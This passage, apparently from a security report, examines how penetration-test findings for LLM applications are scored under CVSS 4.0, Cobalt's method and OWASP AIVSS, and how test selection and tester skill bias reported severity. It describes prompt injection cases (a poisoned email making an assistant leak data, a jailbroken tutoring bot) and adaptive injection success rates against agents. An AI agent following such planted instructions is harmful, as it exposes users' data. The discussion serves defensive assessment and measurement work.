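User interaction now has three values. "Passive" covers ordinary use, such as asking for a summary, and "active" covers deliberate steps, such as clicking through a warning. Version 4.0 also splits attack complexity into two metrics, one for defences the attacker has to get past and one for conditions in the target system. The filter in the example belongs under the first. Neither metric clearly covers an attack that sometimes fails just because the model's replies vary.

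These changes make some choices clearer but hardly narrow the gap in the example. If both raters treat the assistant and the file store as one system and count the request for a summary as passive, their scores are 7.1 and 2.1, because they still disagree about the filter, the account and the amount of data.

Raters can adjust the base score for known attacks and for the client's own circumstances. Under the version 4.0 specification of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, any settings they leave alone default to the values that assume the highest severity, so skipping this step will often make a finding look worse than it is. It can also make a finding look less serious than it is, because raters may raise the base metrics if the client's systems are less well protected than usual.

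### Likelihood multiplied by impact

Cobalt's main severity rating uses a different method, adapted from one by OWASP. Cobalt's *What's in a Pentest Report* explains that testers score likelihood and impact from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They then multiply the two scores, and Cobalt's *Severity Levels* classes a product of 25 as critical, 16 to 24 as high, 5 to 15 as medium, 2 to 4 as low and 1 as informational.

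A finding is therefore serious only if it scores at least 4 for both impact and likelihood. A flaw with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 scores 15, which is rated medium.

For the email flaw, the first rater might choose a likelihood of 4, because anyone can write such an email and many examples are public, and an impact of 5, because the assistant can open contracts. The score would be 20. The second might choose a likelihood of 2 because of the filter and an impact of 2 because only a few lines leaked, for a score of 4. If the first rater lowered the likelihood by one point, the finding would drop from high to medium.

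When Cobalt assesses a flaw's impact, it considers lost money, damage to reputation and the client's circumstances, all of which a CVSS base score leaves out. The same flaw could therefore be rated high for a law firm and medium for a company whose files contain little of value. These ratings help the client decide what to repair first, but they make it harder to compare types of test. If a larger share of findings is rated serious in LLM tests, the reason could be that clients connect LLM applications to more valuable data, rather than that the applications have worse flaws.

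Cobalt could show how much its figures depend on the rating method. According to its *Introducing CVSS Scores and More Pentest Reporting Enhancements*, all new findings also get a CVSS 3.1 rating. If the company published the shares of LLM and web findings rated serious on each scale, readers could see whether the gap appears on both. But the same testers assign both ratings, so a tester who overestimates a flaw on one scale would probably overestimate it on the other.

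### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the AI system can do. The current version is dated March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP designed AIVSS for agents, and the email assistant is a simple agent.

The rater gives the system 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as how far it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, how much its behaviour varies and how long it remembers things. The calculation then has three steps:

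1. Subtract the CVSS score from 10 to find how far it could still rise.
2. Multiply that by the sum of the factors divided by 10, and by a number for how far attackers have developed the exploit (0.97 by default). Add the result to the CVSS score.
3. Multiply the total by 1 if defences are weak or missing, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

The factors leave room for judgement too. A system gets 0.5 for language if people use ordinary language only to look things up, and 1 if their words directly control its tools. The assistant looks things up with a search tool, so either value is defensible. Suppose the first rater's factors add up to 5 and the second's to 2.5, and neither gives any credit for defences. The first rater's score then rises from 7.1 to 8.5, and the second's from 2.1 to 4.0, just enough to be medium.

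If the second rater counted the filter as a strong defence, the 4.0 would fall to 2.7. But this rater has already lowered the CVSS score because of the filter, so the filter would count twice. OWASP tells raters to assume weak defences unless they can show otherwise. It also describes the 0.67 multiplier as a provisional value that its designers agreed on, to be adjusted once there is data.

With weak defences, AIVSS can only raise a flaw's CVSS score or leave it unchanged. Of OWASP's ten example flaws, six are high or critical on CVSS 4.0, and all ten are on AIVSS. OWASP argues that an SQL injection does more harm in an agent that can read the stolen data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool. This is plausible, but the size of the increase comes from a formula that nobody has yet checked against actual damage. A firm that used AIVSS for agents and CVSS for websites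 would report a gap between them even if the underlying flaws were equally severe, and OWASP warns that the two scores aren't directly comparable.

### How much raters disagree about ordinary flaws

Testers also disagree about flaws they have known for decades. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each rate four flaws using version 3.1. The researchers chose common flaws, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and studied three metrics that experts had called difficult.

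Participants agreed least on Scope of the three metrics. For each of the five flaws examined, about 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed", which is hardly more agreement than chance would produce. One participant compared people's answers to coin tosses.

In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker leaves a script on a page and it runs when someone visits. FIRST's guidance counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants chose "required" for that metric. An employee who asks for a summary of a poisoned email is in much the same position as that visitor. Testers have less guidance for this case because FIRST wrote its examples for version 3.1 before LLM applications were common.

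Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) were in a different band, 27 higher and 24 lower.

People who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate. Those who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of all raters had never read it.

These numbers probably overstate the disagreement in finished test reports. Wunder and colleagues picked metrics they expected to cause trouble, and participants worked alone from short descriptions, whereas 55% of them said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work. But organisations that routinely rate flaws also disagree. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) gives an agreement rate of 82.2% between Microsoft and NVD, apparently for 320 metric values across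 40 flaws. If the disagreements fell at random, the two would agree on all eight metrics for about one flaw in five.

### Studies of ratings for AI flaws

There is much less research on how people rate AI flaws, and no published study appears to have had a group of human testers rate the same prompt injection. The available studies compare scoring methods or use LLMs as raters.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) includes ratings of eight prompt injection attacks, which three LLMs assessed using OWASP's older risk method. Two attacks were rated critical, four high and two medium. One critical attack and one high attack had the same scores on 13 of 15 factors and differed by a single point on the other two, the skill an attacker needs and the harm to privacy. The study doesn't measure how far human testers would agree, but it shows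 that small differences in their scores could change an attack's rating.

CVSS scores were much lower in *SkillVetBench* (2026), a study of add-on "skills" that give AI agents new instructions and abilities. The average CVSS 4.0 score was 3.57 for skills with prompt injection and 1.84 for those that exposed data, both in the low band. An LLM judge still classed the data-exposing skills as suspicious, because their written instructions could lead an agent to send data out. *SkillVetBench* treats this mismatch as a weakness of CVSS. That may be right, but the judge could also have been too suspicious, and a skill that someone could misuse isn't the same as a leak that a tester has demonstrated.

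The two studies rated different things, so their results don't contradict each other. But the results make it hard to claim that standard methods generally overrate the severity of AI flaws. The choice of method could raise or lower the share of flaws rated serious.

### When disagreement biases the comparison

If testers are as likely to rate a finding too high as too low, individual ratings are unreliable but the total can still be about right. The repeat ratings by Wunder's participants were close to this balance, with 27 increases and 24 decreases.

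Random mistakes can still distort the share of findings rated serious, because most findings aren't serious and so more get overrated than underrated. Suppose that 10 of 100 web findings and 30 of 100 LLM findings are truly serious, and that testers misrate one finding in ten, whether serious or not. Among the web findings, they miss one serious flaw and overrate nine others, so they report 18 as serious. Among the LLM findings, they miss three and overrate seven, so they report 34. The true ratio is 3 to 1, but the reported one is less than 2 to 1. So if testers are equally unreliable on both kinds of finding, the published gap is probably too small.

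The opposite happens if testers are much less reliable on LLM findings. Suppose that 12% of findings were truly serious, both in LLM tests and in all others. Random mistakes alone would raise the LLM figure to 32% if testers misclassified about 26% of LLM findings and made no mistakes elsewhere. Testers clearly do make mistakes elsewhere, so their LLM ratings would have to be even worse. Random error is unlikely to explain all of Cobalt's gap, though it could explain part of a smaller one.

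Rating errors matter more when they consistently go in one direction. A firm might have a template that rates every prompt injection as high severity by default, or its testers might score what a model could reach instead of what they extracted. Commercial pressure could also raise ratings. But testers also tend to rate an SQL injection by everything in the database, so scoring the worst case biases the comparison only if they do it more often for LLMs.

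In Cobalt's 2026 figures, the share of LLM test findings rated serious would have been about 19% if testers had rated none of the prompt injections serious, and about 57% if they had rated all of them serious. Even 19% is above the share for all tests, so the gap between LLM tests and all tests doesn't depend entirely on how Cobalt's testers rate prompt injection.

### Harmful text as a finding

The methods differ most when an attack's only result is a bad reply. For example, Cobalt's testers got the tutoring bot to discuss human reproduction with students, but the attack revealed no private data and damaged no system. A rater who chooses "none" for confidentiality, integrity and availability gives it a CVSS score of 0, even if the reply upsets parents. A rater who counts the unsuitable reply as a small loss of integrity, and decides that the attacker needs only a student's account, gives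 it 4.3, which is medium.

Cobalt's method can produce a much higher rating because it counts reputational damage as part of impact. If students could easily repeat the trick and it would hurt the school's reputation, a tester could choose 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact, for a score of 20 (high). Cobalt doesn't give the rating its testers chose. In a similar example from OWASP's AIVSS, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers, which scores 2.1 (low) on CVSS and 7.1 (high) on AIVSS.

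Testers may also start with the severity they think a finding deserves and choose metrics to match. Wunder and colleagues' study included two web weaknesses that do no damage by themselves, one of them a server that reveals its version number. Both should score 0 under the CVSS rules, but fewer than one participant in ten gave either of them that score. One participant admitted to choosing "physical" as the attack vector, as if the attacker had to touch the machine, just to bring the score down to low. A tester convinced that a harmful reply matters could likewise choose metrics to raise its score.

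Security teams don't even agree on whether harmful replies belong in a security report. CyberCX and NVIDIA's Rich Harang, for example, hold different views. None of the firms that published totals appears to have disclosed how it rates such replies.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed a separate scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The scale considers what new capability a jailbreak gives people, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*). The tutoring bot would presumably score close to zero on new capability, and a chatbot that explains how to make napalm would score higher. The scale wouldn't help with mistakes a chatbot makes without being jailbroken, such as a shop's chatbot inventing a refund rule.

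A firm's policy on recording harmful replies affects only its LLM figures, since ordinary websites don't generate replies. Suppose a firm's testers get 20 harmful replies and also have 100 other LLM findings, 25 of them serious. If the firm leaves out the harmful replies, 25% of its LLM findings are serious. That share falls to 21% if it records them all as low severity and rises to 38% if it records them all as high.

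## Which applications are tested, and how skilled the testers are

A testing firm's records cover only the applications that clients paid it to attack and only the flaws that its testers found. LLM applications will look less secure than they are if clients mostly submit their riskiest chatbots, and more secure if testers miss serious flaws. We can't tell from the published totals how large either effect is, but surveys and experiments give some indication.

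### Who buys an LLM test

Most companies with an LLM application seem to have tested it at some point, but far fewer do so regularly. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, 95% of firms said they had run a penetration test on their generative AI applications. According to a Cobalt press release (Business Wire, 2026), only a third of organisations assess them regularly. Both figures could be right if many companies buy one test around a product's launch and then stop.

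*AI pentesting in 2026* (Pentest-Tools.com, 2026), a survey of 158 practitioners, found a similar pattern. About 26% regularly tested AI systems, while 49% did so only when a client or someone in their organisation asked. The survey covered only people who used AI-assisted tools, and fewer than a fifth were penetration testers or red teamers, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely. Still, many LLM tests evidently begin with a specific request, and the reason for the request affects which applications appear in the data.

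Some requests for testing come from customers, who can ask a software supplier for proof of it before they buy. But 86% of organisations in Cobalt's 2026 survey deploy suppliers' tools without such proof, according to *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026). Customer pressure is therefore probably uneven, and many AI tools that companies buy rather than build may never be tested.

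Organisations also test because of regulation and audits. Cobalt reports that, in the same survey, 40% of organisations tested mainly for compliance, while 53% ran a planned testing programme. Rules usually apply to safe and unsafe applications alike, so compliance tests may give a more typical sample than tests that a worried manager orders. However, these percentages cover all kinds of penetration tests, and nobody appears to have published how many LLM tests regulators or auditors required.

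A company may also order a test after an incident has already exposed a weakness in its application. Among the organisations that reported an AI-related incident in Cobalt's survey, the most common type, at 44%, was shadow AI, meaning staff using AI tools without approval. Testing the company's own chatbot would do little to prevent that. Prompt injection affected 34% of these organisations, which had a much clearer reason to buy an LLM test.

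### Cautious buyers and risky applications

Companies that pay for tests are probably more careful about security than those that don't. If so, the tested applications are safer than average and the published figures understate the problem. But a company with a limited budget may test the assistant that can issue refunds and skip the one that only answers questions from public help pages, which would make the tested applications riskier than average.

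The mix of applications tested could by itself make LLM applications look much less secure than ordinary websites. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of findings in risky applications are serious, compared with 10% in simple ones, and that these rates are the same for LLM applications and websites. Suppose also that risky and simple applications produce the same number of findings each. If 80% of the tested LLM applications are risky, but only 10% of the tested websites are, the firm would report that 34% of findings in LLM applications are serious, compared with 13% in websites.

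The differences that firms have measured between clients are smaller than the gap between AI and web tests. In CyberCX's 2025 tests, the share with a severe finding ranged from 22% in financial services to 37.5% in manufacturing and construction, according to the summary of the *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report*. By comparison, half of the AI tests had a severe finding, but only 26% of the web tests did. Industry differences of the size CyberCX found would not fully explain that gap, even if all the AI tests came from the worst industry and all the web tests from the best.

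The Cyentia Institute also found that the organisations that repair their flaws fastest start with about the same share of high-risk findings as the slowest. If repair speed is a fair sign of how careful a company is, testing more careful companies has little effect on the share of findings that are high-risk. It could still affect the number of high-risk flaws per application, which the institute's public summary doesn't cover.

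An application's capabilities may matter much more than its owner. VentureBeat describes tests of one prompt injection attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In a system where the model operated a graphical interface, with no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A firm that mostly tested applications of the second kind would find prompt injection far more often than one that mostly tested the first, even if all the applications used the same model.

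A few clients could also dominate a small dataset. Wade Baker of the Cyentia Institute checked Cobalt's full data and found that no small group of organisations accounted for most of the findings. This is less reassuring for the LLM tests, which probably produced only about 400 findings in the 2026 edition, so a single client with 40 findings would account for a tenth of them.

### What the scope leaves out

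After choosing an application, the client decides which parts the testers may attack. CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms, now expects the scope to cover the whole system, including the system prompt, document search, memory, tools and any other software that acts on the model's output (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). CREST's standard dates from August 2026, so the tests behind the published totals came before it.

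Many clients buy a narrower test. Astra Security's *State of Continuous Pentesting 2026* (2026) reports that 29% of organisations test only one surface, such as a website or an API. At the invented shop, testers limited to the chat window might show that the model follows instructions planted in a support ticket. Without permission to test the order tool, they couldn't show that the ticket exposes customers' orders, and might rate the flaw medium instead of high. But a narrow scope can also raise the share of findings rated serious, because it leaves out minor web flaws.

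The sample may also differ in who built the applications. CyberCX has tested a significant number of systems written mostly by AI, often for organisations that had never developed software themselves. It doesn't say how many of these were LLM applications, but if many were, inexperienced development could account for some of the severe findings in its AI tests. A fair comparison would set those LLM applications against ordinary websites built the same way.

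### First tests and repeat tests

An LLM application is likely to be new, while an ordinary website may have been through several annual tests. The first test of any system should find flaws that have built up since development began. By the third or fourth test, the client has had several chances to fix the worst of them.

CyberCX attributes its AI results largely to companies rushing to deploy these systems without the controls they apply to other technology. If that is right, the gap should shrink as the applications mature and go through more tests.

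Cobalt's fix rates allow a rough estimate of the effect. In the 2025 edition, clients fixed 69% of serious findings and 48% of all findings, which implies that they fixed about 45% of the less serious ones. Suppose a first test produces 100 findings, 32 of them serious. If the client fixes them at these rates, about 10 serious findings and 37 others remain, so 21% of the remaining findings are serious. After another round of fixes at the same rates, the share is 13%, close to Cobalt's figure for all tests.

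So in principle, comparing first tests of LLM applications with third tests of older systems could produce the whole gap. This extreme case assumes that developers add no new flaws, that each test finds exactly the flaws left from the last one, and that clients fix those remaining flaws as readily as new ones. Cobalt's other tests also include many first tests. But even a partial effect could account for several percentage points.

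Published trends are consistent with some improvement over time. The share of CyberCX's web tests with a severe finding fell from 27.5% in 2023 to 24.3% in 2025, and the share for internal networks fell from 74.0% to 66.4%. But these yearly figures mix old clients with new ones, so they don't show how results change when the same system is retested. None of the firms appears to publish results by whether a test was the client's first, second or third.

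Repeat tests could also turn up more serious flaws. Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that testers who can see past findings skip the known problems and look deeper into how an application works. Cobalt sells a platform that provides this history, but the argument is reasonable. The benefit disappears if the client changes testing firms and the new one starts without the records. The supplier may also have replaced an LLM application's model since the last test, so even experienced testers have to check much of the application again.

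### Why testers miss flaws in LLM applications

Testers of ordinary software already have to interpret unclear results. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), a study of security testers, gives the example of a tester who sends a request that should be refused, gets data back, and can't tell whether the data belong to another user. Testers could ask the client, but they try not to because it takes time. A chatbot might also have made the data up, and a tester who guesses wrong will either dismiss a real leak or report a false one.

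A model can also refuse a request several times and then comply. Suppose an attack works in 2% of independent tries. A tester who tries it 20 times has a 33% chance of seeing it work at least once, and one who tries it 200 times has a 98% chance. Two equally skilled testers could reach opposite conclusions because one stopped earlier.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The attack on Claude Opus 4.6 reached a success rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each try had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the attack would almost certainly have worked within 20. Some versions of the attack probably had little chance of working however often the testers repeated them, so changing the attack can help more than repeating it.

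*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed prompt injections succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks. The researchers then revised the injections in response to each agent's behaviour, making up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. A tester who works through a fixed list of known prompts could easily miss an attack that a patient attacker would find.

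The attacks that testers miss may also be the more damaging ones. In the same experiment, revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks when the goal was only to influence its answer, but on 8% when the goal was to make it change something in the application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. Changing a customer's order usually does more harm than putting a false sentence in a reply. If short tests tend to find the easier attacks and miss the more harmful ones, they understate both the number of serious flaws and the share of flaws that are serious.

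Paid tests can't match the effort of a large public competition. Dziemian (2026), of the AI security company Gray Swan, describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, or about 21,000 attempts per model. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Even a large number of failed attacks proves little about an application's security if the attackers weren't very skilled. Willison (2026) wrote of a case with 6,000 failed attempts that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

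### Training and testing guides

Most testers learned to attack LLM applications before there were established qualifications for it. OffSec, which trains and certifies penetration testers, announced an AI course, *AI-300*, in February 2026 in its *January 2026 Content & Platform Update* (2026). The course takes 50 to 100 hours, covers models, document search and agents, and leads to a 24-hour practical exam. Hack The Box, a rival training company, launched its own certificate on April 2 and announced it in *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026).

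CyberCX's figures cover tests up to the end of 2025, and Cobalt published its 2026 edition in April, so hardly any of the LLM tests in either set can have been done by someone with one of these certificates. Many of the testers may still have been good at testing LLM applications. OffSec's *OSCP to OSAI* (2026) argues that holders of the company's main conventional certificate already have the right way of thinking and need to add knowledge of AI systems. OffSec profits from selling that knowledge, and no published study appears to compare how many LLM flaws certified and uncertified testers find.

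CREST has introduced two accreditations for firms that buyers could easily confuse, and only one is relevant to whether a firm finds the flaws in a chatbot. That one, from August 2026, covers whether a firm can test AI systems, and assesses the competence of its testers, its methods and its evidence. According to Tarre, CREST created it because clients were asking firms for proof of their AI testing skills. The other, from July 2026, covers how a firm uses AI in its own testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026) names the first ten firms to receive it.

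Testing guides are older than these qualifications and probably make firms' tests more alike. Kroll uses OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications as a baseline and adds risks specific to the client's business. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites the same list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A tester who uses such a list is unlikely to overlook prompt injection, but still has to decide how many wordings to try and when to give up.

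### How much testers differ

Even experienced professionals find very different flaws in the same system. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten of them to attack a university network of about 8,000 machines, and counted up to ten hours of active work from each. Each participant made between 3 and 13 valid findings. Together they found 49 different flaws, most of which were each found by only one or two people. The most productive participants each found about a quarter of the total. There were probably more flaws that nobody found.

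The results also show how the share of findings rated high or critical can depend on the tester. The researchers scored each finding by severity, giving eight points for critical, five for high and three or fewer for the rest. One participant had four valid findings worth 29 points, so three must have been critical and one high. Another had 13 valid findings worth 44 points, so at most seven can have been high or critical. On the same network, the first tester's share was 100% and the second's was no more than 54%, although the second had found over three times as many flaws.

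A single chatbot is much smaller than a university network, so testers' findings would probably overlap more. Most penetration tests also last a week or two, which gives testers more time to find the same flaws. No one appears to have published a similar experiment on an LLM application.

A testing firm could cheaply estimate how many flaws its testers miss by having two people test the same application separately. Suppose each found ten flaws and four were the same, so each found 40% of the other's flaws. If each also found about 40% of all the flaws, the application would have about 25, of which the two together found 16. The true total would probably be higher, because flaws that are easy for one tester to find are usually easy for the other too.

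### AI agents as testers

AI can make many more attempts than a person, which should help with flaws that appear only occasionally. So far, most testers seem to use it for other work. In CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for scanning, but only 9% used autonomous agents. In the Pentest-Tools.com survey, 74% of practitioners used AI tools for scanning and discovery, compared with 37% for exploiting flaws and combining them into longer attacks. Practitioners most often said the tools' main limitation was understanding business logic, such as the rule that a discount code should work only once per customer.

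Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that the share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% to 9% in a year, and that 78% said fully automated scanners had missed critical flaws. The survey was run by Cobalt, which sells tests done by people. It asked about scanners, which are usually less capable than an agent that can plan and revise an attack.

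In the university experiment, the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall in its better configuration, and nine of its 11 findings were valid. It exploited an old server that the human participants had given up on because their browsers refused to open the page. Eight of the ten people found a way to take control of Windows machines, but ARTEMIS missed it because it had trouble using a graphical interface. It also reported failed logins as successful. ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, so current agents can probably do better.

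One run of an agent is not a reliable test either, though running an agent several times is easier than hiring several people. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four models each attacked the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. The best model fully exploited it in 85 runs and the worst in 25. The models were fairly small or old and the server's flaws were conventional, but the experiment shows how much an agent's results can vary against an unchanged target.

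AI scanners may also add many minor findings to reports, which would lower the share of serious findings without making any application safer. False alarms would have the same effect if nobody removed them. One respondent to the Pentest-Tools.com survey spent two days checking 300 findings from an AI tool and judged 250 of them to be junk. Firms that want to compare their 2026 figures with later ones will need to record which findings came from automated tools.

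### Web specialists and prompt specialists

A tester's background also affects which kinds of flaws end up in the report. Suppose an application has 20 flaws, half of them conventional and half model-specific. A web specialist might find eight of the conventional flaws and two of the model-specific ones, and report that 80% of the findings were conventional. A prompt specialist with the opposite strengths would report 20%.

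A tester's specialty can also change the share of findings that are serious, even when the application is the same. If 20% of the conventional flaws and 40% of the model-specific ones were serious, and each specialist found serious and minor flaws equally easily, an average of 24% of the web specialist's findings would be serious, compared with 36% of the prompt specialist's.

Web specialists may have carried out many of the earlier LLM tests, since few people had much experience with prompt injection. According to the press release on Business Wire, generalist testers often lack the expertise to assess AI systems, and 60% of security professionals in Cobalt's 2026 survey said they needed stronger LLM testing capabilities. If web specialists did run many of the early tests, the early figures overstate the share of findings that were conventional vulnerabilities. That would also help explain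 why prompt injection's share of Cobalt's LLM findings later rose.

The opposite error may become more common if firms follow Cobalt's advice to treat LLM testing as a separate discipline. A specialised team could spend its time on prompts and overlook an order page that shows any customer's order. Using both kinds of specialist would reduce the problem. In the example, one of each working independently would together find an average of 8.4 of the ten flaws of each kind, and conventional flaws would make up the correct 50% of findings.
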